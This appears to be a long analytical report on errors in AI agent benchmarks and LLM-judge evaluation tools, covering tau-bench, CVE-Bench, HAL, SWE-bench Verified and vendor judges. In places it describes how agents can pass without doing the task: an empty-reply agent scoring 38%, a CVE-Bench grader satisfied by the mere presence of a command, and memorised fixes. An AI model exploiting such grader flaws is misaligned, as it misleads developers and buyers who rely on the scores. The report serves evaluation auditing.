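In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks ask for something the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse these requests, so the correct final database is the unchanged one. An agent that sends empty replies also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes all of these tasks. It scored 38%, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. A real agent that scores 50% may therefore have handled half of the requests properly, or it may have done nothing on the impossible tasks and solved only about 19% of the rest.

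The CVE-Bench flaw is similar to judging an agent by what it says. In one type of attack, the agent tells a database to pause if a guess about its contents is right, then measures the delay. The grader searched the database's log for the pause command, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in its request.

The project page for *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* gives each benchmark an overall score, the average of its checklist scores for task validity, outcome validity and reporting. This average is a poor guide to the size of a benchmark's errors, so the checklist is more useful as a list of things to inspect than as a grade. SWE-Lancer scores 61.3 out of 100, although an agent could get full marks on it without solving anything, while WebArena scores 45.4 with an error of about 5% at most. The page also gives τ-bench 100 for task validity, even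 though the paper uses the do-nothing agent as an example of a task validity failure.

### Repairs since the checklist

Zhu and colleagues used CVE-Bench as the checklist's test case and repaired the benchmark. Other teams have released checked editions of two more benchmarks. One is WebArena Verified, from the software company ServiceNow (mentioned in *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), and the other is OSWorld-Verified (cited in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026).

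Princeton now offers *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which keeps 26 of the original 50 tasks. It leaves out tasks whose answer key has the wrong passenger details, requires a cancellation that the policy forbids, or depends on a date that has already passed.

Correcting the answer keys doesn't by itself stop an inactive agent from passing. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark released more than a year after the checklist, changed the scoring rule so that empty and malformed outputs count as failures. When its developers applied only this change to the original tasks, small models such as Qwen3.5-4B scored substantially lower, because some of their earlier passes had come from such outputs.

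### A scaffold that went ungraded half the time

Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) compares agents on nine benchmarks with the same software and publishes the agents' costs and full logs. Its paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), covers 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000, and lists eliminating common implementation bugs among the benefits of shared software. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) recomputed parts of the HAL and τ²-bench leaderboards from their published files, without running an agent or calling a model.

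HAL ran the same models on τ-bench's airline tasks under two scaffolds. Tool-Calling was written for this benchmark, while the Generalist is meant to work on many. HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page listed o4-mini, at its high reasoning setting, at 56% with Tool-Calling and 18% with the Generalist. Across nine models, the Generalist scored 13 points lower on the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database. A reader would conclude that a general-purpose scaffold does much worse than a specialised one.

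Liu traced the gap to how conversations ended. The grader runs only if the agent calls a closing tool, such as a transfer to a human colleague, or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist often finished its work, sent a closing message and exited. The simulated customer usually didn't reply with the stop signal, so the grader never compared the databases, and HAL stored the run as a failure. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations but only 51% of the Generalist's.

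To find the missing grades, Liu separated the agent's own actions from the rest of each record, replayed them in the benchmark's environment and applied the benchmark's own rule. The Generalist's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, level with Tool-Calling, whose rate barely changed. These are the results for five of the nine models:

| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist, as published | Generalist, every run graded |
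|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |

Although the overall result is a tie, the Generalist still trails for seven of the nine models, and the order reverses only for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each figure for the Generalist comes from 40 to 82 runs, so its margin of error is roughly 11 to 15 points, and most of the remaining gaps could be due to chance.

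The tie also doesn't prove that the two scaffolds serve customers equally well. Most of the Generalist's gain comes from tasks that only require looking something up. The benchmark passes these whenever the database is unchanged, which is the weakness that the do-nothing agent exploited. Liu applied the same lenient rule to both scaffolds, so the comparison is fair, but some of the new passes may be undeserved. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist's rate rose only from 28% to 33%. Those passes are more convincing because the agent made the required change itself in all 23 newly passed runs.

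### Doubled costs and actions the agent never took

HAL also reports what each agent cost to run, so buyers can see whether a small gain in accuracy is worth the money. Its software can log one model call twice, once in the wrapper code and once in the wrapper's call to the model's provider. Both records carry the same token count, and HAL added them together. Whether this happened depended on the scaffold and the provider. Of 134 runs with logs, 70 were listed at exactly double the true cost and 46 at the correct cost. With Tool-Calling, a run of Claude Opus 4.1 at high reasoning was listed at $149.98 but cost $74.99.

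On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the listed costs were correct for all ten runs under the simplest scaffold but about twice the true cost for most runs under the other two. Doubling only some costs can change which agent looks cheaper, whereas doubling all of them would not. For example, if an agent that really costs $60 is listed at $120 next to one correctly listed at $80, a buyer trying to save money would choose the $80 agent.

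The third error affected the saved trajectories. To grade a run, τ-bench resets the database and carries out the reference solution to get the expected final state. It runs that solution through the same function that records the agent's actions, so the reference actions end up in the agent's list. Liu found them in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of these, the agent had called no tools, yet the record showed a complete and correct solution. An LLM judge that read such a record could easily pass an agent that had done nothing, and a developer who trained a model on it would be training the model on the reference solution.

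Deleting the reference actions from the end of each record misses some of them, because in some runs the scaffold added its closing message after the grader had finished, leaving the reference actions in the middle of the record. Liu made this mistake in the first version of the audit, which missed 73 graded runs, and later posted a correction. With the revised method, rerunning the grader at the point where each conversation ended reproduced the recorded result for all 1,951 graded records.

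### Re-grading old runs with new code

Benchmark maintainers correct their grading code and answer keys, and must then decide what to do about old scores. τ²-bench offers a command that re-grades saved runs with the current code. Liu tried this command with four versions of the evaluator and found three kinds of result.

The maintainers had announced a change to the banking tasks and warned that scores from before and after it weren't comparable. The new code corrected false fails and, in Liu's tests, didn't turn any pass into a fail. But it reversed the order of 4 of the 136 pairs among 17 entries and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

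For the airline tasks, the maintainers listed the corrections without such a warning. The new version changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks. When Liu re-graded 800 older conversations, 77 verdicts changed, some to pass and others to fail. Models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places. A leaderboard that re-grades only some of its entries would therefore compare scores from two different graders.

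The telecom tasks produced the largest error. Some of these runs use a solo mode, in which the agent works without a simulated customer. The command detects this mode by checking the file for one specific agent name. Four files came from a closely related agent with a different name, so the command rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, and every replayed action that needed one of those tools failed. The command printed a warning for each failure but still reported a score. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 percentage points, in one case from 99% to 17%. A companion file with the recognised name kept its original score, which confirms that the name check was the cause.

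### Why the errors went unnoticed, and what happened next

None of these errors stopped a program or produced an impossible value. An ungraded run looks like a failed one, $149.98 is a believable price for fifty tasks, and some agents do score 17%. The individual design choices were also sensible. Adding up all logged calls seems a safe way to include every call, and grading a conversation when it ends seems natural. The errors came from how software written by different people interacted, so a reviewer who checked any one piece would probably have approved it. Liu found the errors only by recomputing the scores from more detailed records.

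Liu reported the HAL errors on 3 September 2026. By 7 October the maintainers had reproduced all three and added notes to the leaderboard. In the notes, they warned that some costs are too high, marked the Generalist's airline scores as a lower bound that can't be directly compared with Tool-Calling's, and told users to remove the reference actions from the trajectories. But they did not change the archived files or the published numbers. Anyone who had already downloaded the data or copied a score into a paper would not see the warnings.

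The response on the benchmarks' own sites was slower. As of 3 November, the maintainers had still not replied to Liu's reports about τ-bench and τ²-bench, and a volunteer's correction to the name check was waiting for approval. However, τ²-bench has followed good practice since version 2.0.0 by keeping old and new results on separate tabs, with a warning not to compare them.

### Four checks on the evaluator

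Liu proposes four checks that use information the evaluation software already has:

- Publish the graded fraction next to each score, and count ungraded runs separately from failures.
- Calculate cost only from the root records, which are the outermost record of each model call, and publish the ratio between the total over all records and the total over root records. A ratio of exactly 2 points to double counting.
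- Label every recorded action with its source: the agent, the simulated user or the grader.
- Name the version of the evaluator and of the task data behind each score. After any re-grading, publish the old and new results for each task, and stop the re-grading if too many replayed actions fail.

The graded fraction reveals that something is wrong but not what the correct score is. With a success rate of 30% and a graded fraction of 51%, the true rate could be anywhere from 30%, if every ungraded run failed, to 79%, if they all succeeded. Excluding the ungraded runs would give about 59%, which is also far from Liu's 43%. The runs that ended in the expected way were not a random sample of all runs, so their success rate was a poor estimate of the success rate of the rest.

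These checks also assume that the grading rule is right. The do-nothing agent could pass its 38% of τ-bench tasks with a graded fraction of 100%, a correct cost and every action properly labelled. Catching such a flaw requires a checklist like the one by Zhu and colleagues, or someone who reads the tasks and the runs. For archives that no one will change, Liu suggests including a file of known errors in the download.

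### What repairs did to Terminal-Bench and CORE-Bench

Even a carefully checked benchmark can need many repairs. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. It went through human review, automated review and attempts to cheat before its release, but within months users had filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks. Buchanan and colleagues used AI agents to sort the reports and read the tasks and logs, and they changed 28 tasks, with maintainers approving each repair.

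In more than half of these tasks, the tests didn't match the instructions. One task asked the agent to make a database query faster, but its tests failed any agent that changed even one byte of the database file, a condition the instructions didn't mention. Twelve tasks had broken since release because a software package or website had changed. Others allowed too little memory or time even for the reference solution.

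The researchers ran 19 agents on the old and repaired versions. The ranking stayed nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958, but individual scores moved by up to 12 points and agents moved by up to three places. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, gained about 7 points more than the general trend and rose three places, while the two weakest agents fell further behind. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so only agents that could solve hard tasks benefited. A test that rejects good work lowers strong agents' scores more than weak agents' scores, so the gap between them looks smaller than it is.

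The time limit mattered as much as the faulty tasks. More than half of the failed attempts on the repaired version ran out of time. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex scaffold than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's basic scaffold. When the researchers raised the limit to as much as 32 times the original, most of that gap disappeared.

HAL had an even larger correction on CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, scored 77.8% with automated grading and 95.5% after people checked its work. The Princeton team then declared the benchmark solved. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) attributes the low automated score to a rule that required the agent's numbers to match the published ones too closely. The paper also lists a scoring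 bug that lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16% on HCAST, a set of tasks from METR.

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of τ-bench's airline tasks and found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had cut leading agents' measured pass^5 by nearly half. Pass^5 is especially vulnerable to such errors because one unfair failure in five attempts fails the whole task.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

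OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems and keep 500. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, gives two reasons for no longer reporting scores on the benchmark.

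First, the tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In about a third of the 138, the tests required details that the problem never specified. In one case, the tests imported a function called get_annotation, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

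The 59.4% is a share of the problems that o3 struggled with, and comes to 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16.4%. An agent that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best score at the time. Further progress would therefore have come mostly from passing tests that a good programmer would be expected to fail.

The second reason is that some of the problems were in the models' training data. The problems and their solutions come from public projects. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test what GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized, trying different prompts over 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for certain tasks. Gemini did so when given little more than a task's identification number.

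Faulty tests lower scores and memorised solutions raise them, but the two errors don't cancel out, because a model that remembers the original fix also knows the function name that the tests require but the problem description doesn't give. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included a parameter it recalled from the project's release notes. A rising score could therefore mean that newer models have seen more of the answers.

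OpenAI's evidence shows that models had seen some of the problems, but not how much this raised their scores. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, tried to isolate the effect of familiarity. They matched SWE-bench Verified problems with similar ones from the same projects that were not in the benchmark, and asked models to name the file that needed changing. GPT-4.1 had the right file among its three guesses for 71% of the benchmark problems and 61% of the others. With 100 pairs, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −3 to +23 points, so the experiment couldn't establish whether familiarity helped.

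In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for an earlier benchmark that had broken tasks. The leading score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken too, and the company withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, an agent that scores 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of them have tests so weak that incomplete solutions pass, and others may let an agent guess what the tests require. Because agents can pass broken tasks, a reader can't correct the score by adding 30 points.

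Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark but still uses the 484 problems it could validate on its own systems.

### How common such errors are

An audit can prove that an error exists and measure its effect on particular scores. It usually can't show how common such errors are, because auditors don't choose benchmarks at random and an audit that finds nothing is less likely to be published. Liu examined two leaderboards and expects similar errors elsewhere, since every conversational benchmark needs a rule for when a run ends and every new scaffold may end its runs differently. That reasoning justifies checking other leaderboards but doesn't give an error rate. OpenAI's first audit looked only at problems that a model often failed, which is a poor way to find tests that are too easy to pass.

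In the broadest survey, Wang and colleagues had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported a major flaw in 25.7% of all tasks and in 20.6% of those that test agents and tool use. When people checked 56 of the major flaws, they fully confirmed 73%, or 91% counting partial matches. On three benchmarks with known flaws, a version of the agent missed between 17% and 38% of those flaws. False alarms raise the estimate and missed flaws lower it, so a rate of roughly a fifth to a quarter of tasks is plausible, though not precise. The survey covered only the tasks and their grading rules, so it would not detect a grader that never ran or a cost that was counted twice.

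Some benchmark flaws have no agreed correction. Experts tried to settle 30 columns of disputed answers for *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), a repaired benchmark for agents that build data pipelines. Pairs of experts agreed on average only 57.8% of the time, so the researchers deleted the columns instead of correcting them.

An outsider can also check a leaderboard by running the agents again, but this is a much less sensitive test than re-grading the saved runs, which avoids the noise that new runs add. Inspect Evals, a public collection of benchmark implementations, has its own version of τ²-bench, where GPT-5 scored 58.0% on the airline tasks, compared with 62.5% on the official leaderboard. The standard error was 7.1 points, so the difference could easily be chance, and a grading error of the same size would go undetected.

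Re-grading requires public trajectories and code, but publishing them can expose solutions to the benchmark's tasks. Yang and colleagues searched the web for 20 SWE-bench tasks and found a page related to the task for 35 of their 40 queries, with the solution directly reachable for 7. HAL encrypts its logs to keep automated programs from collecting them and publishes the decryption script for human readers. OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately, for the same reason. But outsiders can't re-grade runs they can't see, so a private leaderboard may have no known errors only because nobody has been able to check it.

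## What commercial evaluation tools tell their users

Companies that grade their own agents with a commercial tool have every trajectory, unlike outsiders who want to check a private leaderboard. But the vendor may not reveal which model judged the trajectories, what prompt it used, or whether either has changed. Most of what these companies know about their scores comes from the vendor's documentation.

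### How many teams rely on LLM judges

In two surveys from late 2025, about half of respondents used LLM judges. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked people with an agent in production or in a pilot how they evaluated it. Of the 31 who answered, 52% used LLM judges, 74% used human checks and 42% used rules. Respondents could give more than one answer. With so few respondents, the 95% margin of error on the 52% is about 18 percentage points. Since 39% used both a judge and human checks, about 13% used a judge without human checks.

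LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* reports similar figures from 1,340 responses, with 53.3% using LLM judges and 59.8% using human review. These percentages appear to cover only organisations that run evaluations. Since 29.5% of respondents run none, about 38% of all respondents would be using an LLM judge. Neither survey used a random sample. Pan and colleagues recruited through AI events and professional networks, and LangChain, which sells an evaluation tool, drew 63% of its responses from the technology industry.

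In interviews with 20 teams, Pan and colleagues found that every team with an LLM judge also had people review some of the results. Two teams sent low-confidence answers to experts and spot-checked a random share of the rest. The random check is more dependable because LLM judges of phone agents rated their confidence "high" almost every time.

### What five vendors document

The table below compares LLM judges from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, the data-platform company Databricks and the monitoring company Splunk. It draws on Microsoft's *Agent evaluators*, Amazon Web Services' (AWS) *Built-in evaluators* and other AWS pages, Google Cloud's *Details for managed rubric-based metrics*, Databricks' *How quality, cost, and latency are assessed by Agent Evaluation (legacy)* and Splunk's reference page for *evaluators*. The Databricks guide covers an older version of the company's software, and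 the Splunk column covers judges that customers define themselves.

| | Microsoft Foundry | Amazon AgentCore | Google Cloud | Databricks | Splunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric definition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Customer writes it |
| Judge prompt | Not in the guide | For at least some evaluators | Not in the guide | Not in the guide | Customer writes it |
| Judge model named | Customer supplies it | No | Yes | No | Yes, GPT-4.1 mini by default |
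| Customer can choose the judge | Yes, among OpenAI models | Only outside the built-in evaluators | In custom metrics | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Default pass mark | 3 of 5 in the samples | None given | None given | None, judges answer yes or no | None, yes or no by default |
| Aggregation | A verdict per evaluator | Mean score per evaluator | Share of criteria met | Every judge must pass | Three judges, rule not given |
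| Version in the result | Not in the samples | No | Not listed, but customers can fix it in advance | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

A vendor's documentation describes what the vendor promises, which doesn't establish how well the product works. A judge may be excellent even if the vendor doesn't name it, and full documentation doesn't rule out a judge that passes almost everything. Splunk's default model, for example, passed 96% of customer-service conversations in Im's study, although with a different prompt. Customers can measure a judge's accuracy only by comparing its verdicts with human labels on their own runs. Documentation does determine whether they can reconstruct a verdict and whether two scores from different months are comparable.

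### Microsoft's judges and matching rules

Microsoft Foundry has nine built-in evaluators for agents. Four assess the whole run, checking whether the agent completed the task, followed its instructions, took an efficient route and understood what the user wanted. The other five check tool calls, for example whether the agent chose the right tools and used their results correctly. Every evaluator except the one for route efficiency needs a judge model, which the customer supplies. Microsoft recommends GPT-5 mini for complex evaluations.

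The evaluators for task completion, instructions and intent are previews, which Microsoft doesn't recommend for production workloads. It also advises customers to avoid several of the tool evaluators if the agent uses web search, a code interpreter or certain other tools.

The judge grades intent from 1 to 5, and a threshold turns the grade into a pass or a fail. Microsoft's sample result contains a grade of 4, a threshold of 3, a pass and a short reason. The guide doesn't say that 3 is the default, but its samples use no other threshold. Including the threshold in the result is good practice because readers can see how far the run was from failing.

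The sample result doesn't include the judge model or the evaluator's version. A customer can look up the judge in the test's configuration, if someone has kept it, but the evaluator's version isn't there either. Neither record would therefore show that pass rates from before and after Microsoft's revision of the intent evaluator came from different versions.

The evaluator of routes, called Task Navigation Efficiency, uses no judge. It compares the agent's tool calls with a list of expected steps, using whichever of three matching rules the customer selects:

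- With an exact match, the agent must take the expected steps in the expected order and no others.
- With an in-order match, the expected steps must appear in the right order, but extra steps are allowed.
- With an any-order match, the expected steps must all appear somewhere.

Suppose an airline expects its agent to look up a reservation, cancel it and book a new flight. These are invented results for 100 runs:

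| Agent's tool calls | Runs | Exact | In order | Any order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up, cancel, book | 60 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Look up, search flights, cancel, book | 20 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Look up, book, cancel | 12 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Look up, book | 8 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Pass rate | | 60% | 80% | 92% |

The metric's name is accurate only under the exact-match rule. Under either of the other two rules, an agent that searched for flights thirty times before booking would still pass as efficient.

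Microsoft's sample result for this evaluator lists a pass, a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 1.0, but not the matching rule used. Precision here is the share of the agent's steps that were expected, so 0.85 means the agent took some extra steps. An exact match would have failed such a run, yet the sample configuration on the same page selects an exact match. Either the sample result came from a different setting or one of the two samples is wrong. A customer who received this result without its configuration couldn't tell which rule produced the pass.

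Microsoft's definition and sample result also conflict for the evaluator that checks whether an agent followed its instructions. Microsoft describes the evaluator as pass or fail, but the sample result includes a threshold of 3 and no grade to compare with it.

Amazon handles the matching rules better. Code in AWS's *Dataset evaluations* lists the three rules as separate evaluators with names such as "TrajectoryExactOrderMatch". Amazon's results always include the evaluator's name, so users can see which rule produced each score.

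### Amazon's fixed judges

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a service for building and running agents. Its evaluation tool left preview in March with 13 built-in evaluators, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available* (2026). The tool can continuously grade a sample of live conversations or grade chosen runs on request.

Customers can't change a built-in evaluator's model or prompt. AWS doesn't name the model, but it discloses more about the prompts. AWS's *Skill evaluators*, a guide to two evaluators for agents that load written instructions, refers readers to a separate page for the exact prompts. AWS's *Create evaluator* explains that the console can load templates from various built-in evaluators as a starting point for customers' own.

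AWS also runs evaluators from two open-source libraries, DeepEval and AutoEval. According to AWS's *Third-party evaluators*, these use the same unnamed model as the built-in evaluators. Customers can't select a library version; AWS decides which to run and when to upgrade. AWS says it has tested its own evaluators but makes no claims about the quality of the third-party ones.

A customer who wants more control can derive an evaluator from an existing one or write a new one:

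| Type of evaluator | Who chooses the model | Who writes the prompt and scale |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in | AWS | AWS |
| Managed third-party | AWS | The library, in a version that AWS chooses |
| Derived | Customer | AWS or the library |
| Custom | Customer | Customer, except for the end of the prompt |

AWS's examples of derived and custom evaluators name a dated release of Claude, so the customer knows exactly which model produced the scores. But a derived evaluator takes its prompt from the original evaluator, so an improvement to the original might change the derived evaluator's scores. Customers don't fully control custom evaluators either, because AWS adds output format instructions to the end of the prompt.

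In January 2026, AWS's evaluation results (*EvaluationResultContent*) included fields for the evaluator's name, the score, a label, an explanation and the number of tokens used, but none for the judge model, prompt version or pass mark. A built-in evaluator's identifier is its name, such as "Builtin.Helpfulness", so the identifier would stay the same if AWS replaced the model behind the evaluator.

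Amazon is more open about its separate service for evaluating models. AWS's page *Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet* lists the prompts the service uses with that model as judge. The lack of a named judge in AgentCore is therefore a choice about that product, not a general company rule.

### How an unannounced update could move a trend line

AWS promises in *Evaluators* to keep improving its built-in evaluators. This helps customers who want the best current evaluation, but it can mislead those who compare this month's score with last month's, because the evaluator may have changed in between. The guide doesn't mention advance notice of improvements or a way to keep using the old version.

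Suppose the airline's agent completes 70% of its requests, month after month. The judge passes 95% of the successes and 40% of the failures, so the dashboard shows 78.5%. The vendor then improves the judge, which now passes only 10% of the failures:

| | Agent's true rate | Rate on the dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 70% | 78.5% |
| After the update | 70% | 69.5% |
| After the update, with a better agent | 78% | 76.3% |

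The dashboard shows a nine-point fall although the agent hasn't changed. AWS lets customers set alarms on these graphs, and an alarm at 75% would send the airline's engineers looking for a fault that doesn't exist. If the airline improved its agent in the same week, the graph would still fall by about two points, and the airline might undo the improvement. An update that made the judge more lenient could hide a real decline in the agent's performance.

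This risk follows from how the product works, though there is no record here of AWS changing the judge. A customer would have trouble noticing such a change. AWS's *Understanding results and output* recommends grading a batch of conversations before and after a change to the agent, and gives sample code that matches the two sets of scores by evaluator name. If the judge also changed between the two batches, the whole difference in scores would appear to come from the agent.

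The code also assigns a score of zero to any evaluator that is missing from the second batch. If the helpfulness evaluator scored 0.81 before the change and wasn't included afterwards, the table would show a fall of 0.81.

The airline can re-grade the old conversations on the same day as the new ones, so that the same judge grades both. To check a live graph, it can save a few hundred conversations and re-grade them every week. If their average shifts by more than the judge's usual variation, the evaluator must have changed, because the conversations are the same. AWS's results also include token counts. If the number of input tokens changes for an identical conversation, then the judge's prompt, its model or the way AWS prepares the conversation has changed.

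Zhang and Yang advise testing a new judge on about 200 items before switching to it. This is harder with a commercial tool, because customers can't test an update in advance if the vendor doesn't announce it.

### Google's metric versions and generated criteria

Google Cloud gives each managed metric a version number and lists the judge models the metric uses, with the number of calls to each. For example, the metric for task success in long conversations makes two calls to Gemini 3.1 Pro and five to Gemini 3 Flash. Customers get the latest version by default but can pin a specific one with a short addition to their code. This removes much of the risk that changes in the evaluation will distort a trend in scores, although Google doesn't state whether pinning the metric's version also pins the exact release of the judge models.

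Google's *Agent and model evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA* argues that consistent scoring in tests and on live traffic lets customers attribute a drift in production scores to the agent. This holds only if the metric version and the judge stay the same, which isn't the default. Live scores can also drift because users start making harder requests. For example, an airline's agent may do worse during a week of storms without any change to the agent or the judge.

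Many of Google's metrics use what it calls adaptive rubrics. A model reads the request, the agent's instructions and its list of tools, writes pass-or-fail criteria for that case, and grades the run on them. The score is the share of criteria the run meets. This spares developers from writing a rubric for every request, but the criteria can vary. For the Denver booking, a model might write four criteria about the refund rule, the customer's consent, the cancellation and the new flight. The agent would meet all four and score 100%. If a fifth criterion ruled out charges the customer hadn't asked for, the same run would score 80%. Developers can review the generated criteria and reuse them, which prevents such shifts.

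The task success metric also focuses on visible outcomes and confirmations in the agent's replies rather than on particular tool calls. A judge that relied on the confirmation in the Denver run would miss the $35 bag.

Two of Google's metrics have nearly identical descriptions but can score the same reply very differently. Both check whether the source material supports the sentences in a reply. If one sentence out of ten is unsupported, the reply scores 0.9 on the hallucination metric but 0 on the grounding metric, which gives 0 to any reply with an unsupported sentence.

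Google describes the grounding score as ranging from 0 to 1, but under its scoring rules a reply can only score exactly 0 or 1. A reply with any unsupported or contradicted sentence scores 0. Any other reply is scored by its share of acceptable sentences, which is always 100% because the only remaining labels, "supported" and one for sentences that need no support, both count as acceptable. An average grounding score of 0.8 therefore means that 80% of replies had no unsupported or contradicted sentences, not that 80% of sentences were acceptable.

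### One verdict from several judges

The older Databricks tool combines its judges' verdicts into one per request, and the request fails if any judge fails it. As with the five checks in *MM-ToolSandBox*, many good replies can fail overall even if each judge only occasionally fails one by mistake.

The tool uses different judges depending on whether the customer provides reference answers. With reference answers, it checks whether the reply is correct and whether the agent found enough source material. Without them, it checks whether the reply is relevant and whether at least one retrieved passage is relevant. An airline that added reference answers to its test set would therefore change what its pass rate measures, even if the requests and the agent stayed the same.

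The tool also names a root cause for each failure, which is the first judge in a fixed order that the reply failed. Safety is fourth in that order. If a reply is both unsupported by its sources and unsafe, the tool reports the missing support as the root cause, so a chart of root causes would undercount unsafe replies. The separate percentages for each judge don't have this problem. In conversations with several turns, the tool gives the judges only the last turn, which for the Denver booking would be the message that omits the bag.

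Splunk's custom evaluators use three judges by default. The reference page doesn't explain how the tool combines their verdicts, and the default settings name only one model for all three. Three copies of one model are a weak safeguard. Mohammadi found no measurable gain from a majority vote among three gradings.

### Default pass marks

Many customers will keep a tool's default pass mark, but these defaults differ widely. Agno's *AgentAsJudgeEval*, part of a library for building agents, gives a pass or fail unless the developer asks for a grade from 1 to 10. A graded run needs a 7 to pass. Solace, which makes software for connecting systems and agents, sets the mark in its *Evaluators* at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Google sets it at 0.8 in agents-cli, a command-line tool for agent developers.

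Min-max normalisation, applied to the ends of each scale, makes the marks comparable. A grade of 3 out of 5 has a position of (3 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.50, and a grade of 4 has a position of 0.75:

| Tool | Pass mark | Position on the scale | Run graded 3 of 5 | Run graded 4 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry, sample | 3 of 5 | 0.50 | Pass | Pass |
| Solace | 0.5 | 0.50 | Pass | Pass |
| Agno, numeric mode | 7 of 10 | 0.67 | Fail | Pass |
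| Google agents-cli | 0.8 | 0.80 | Fail | Fail |

For the earlier invented batch of 100 runs graded from 1 to 5, the pass rate would be 85% with Microsoft's or Solace's pass mark, 55% with Agno's and 10% with Google's. The real tools might differ less or more. A judge's grades don't necessarily rise in proportion to the length of the scale, so a run that gets 3 out of 5 may get 7 out of 10. Google's scores are also often the share of criteria met rather than a grade for overall quality.

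A grade's label can also hide how low the mark is. Solace's sample scale runs from "unacceptable" to "excellent", with "adequate" at the midpoint, 0.5. An agent whose answers were all adequate would have a pass rate of 100%.

Whether a score exactly equal to the pass mark passes also matters, because rubrics with few criteria produce many such scores. Agno and Solace state that it passes. Microsoft's guide to Foundry doesn't specify, though the table is based on the assumption that it passes. Google says that a score above 0.8 passes, so an agent that meets four of five criteria would fail if the software follows that wording literally.

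Even a single tool's documentation can leave the pass mark unclear. Microsoft's *Grader* describes the LLM judge in Vally, another of the company's tools for testing agents. It gives a default threshold of 0.5 and equates this with about 3 out of 5, which fits min-max normalisation. But its sample output converts 4.2 out of 5 to 0.84 by dividing by 5, which would make the 0.5 threshold equal to 2.5 out of 5. A run graded 2.8 would pass by division (0.56) but fail by min-max normalisation (0.45).

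The samples don't show where the overall grade of 4.2 comes from either. The scores for the three criteria in that example are 5, 4 and 4, which average 4.33. The judge may set the overall grade separately or weight the criteria unequally, but the guide doesn't specify.

Traceloop's *Execute agent-goal-completeness evaluator* has no default threshold, so the customer must enter one with every request. This takes a little more work but means that someone has chosen the value.

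### When the judge gives no verdict

Tools also have different defaults for runs where the judge fails to answer. Vally tries up to three times and then records a score of zero. Solace's decision-model evaluators, which use models that answer fixed questions, leave errors out of the average. Solace warns that an average of a few successful cases "can look healthy". An outage of the judge model would therefore lower an agent's pass rate in Vally but not necessarily its average in Solace.

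Amazon calculates the mean score from the sessions that an evaluator could score and reports the number of those sessions next to it, so a customer can work out what fraction was graded. In AWS's sample, the evaluator for goal success has a mean of 0.72 over 47 of 50 sessions. If the other three had been scored, the mean for all 50 would have been between 0.68 and 0.74.

The sample's counts don't fit AWS's definitions, however. AWS defines a failed session as one on which at least one evaluator failed, but the sample lists three failed sessions and zero failures for both evaluators. A customer who checked only the evaluators' failure counts would conclude that nothing was missing.

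AWS limits a batch to 500 sessions and keeps the most recent ones if there are more. For an airline with thousands of conversations a day, those 500 might all come from one evening, when customers' requests differ from those in the morning. AWS includes the number of ignored sessions in the results, but the mean covers only the sessions it kept.

### The case for and against fixed judges

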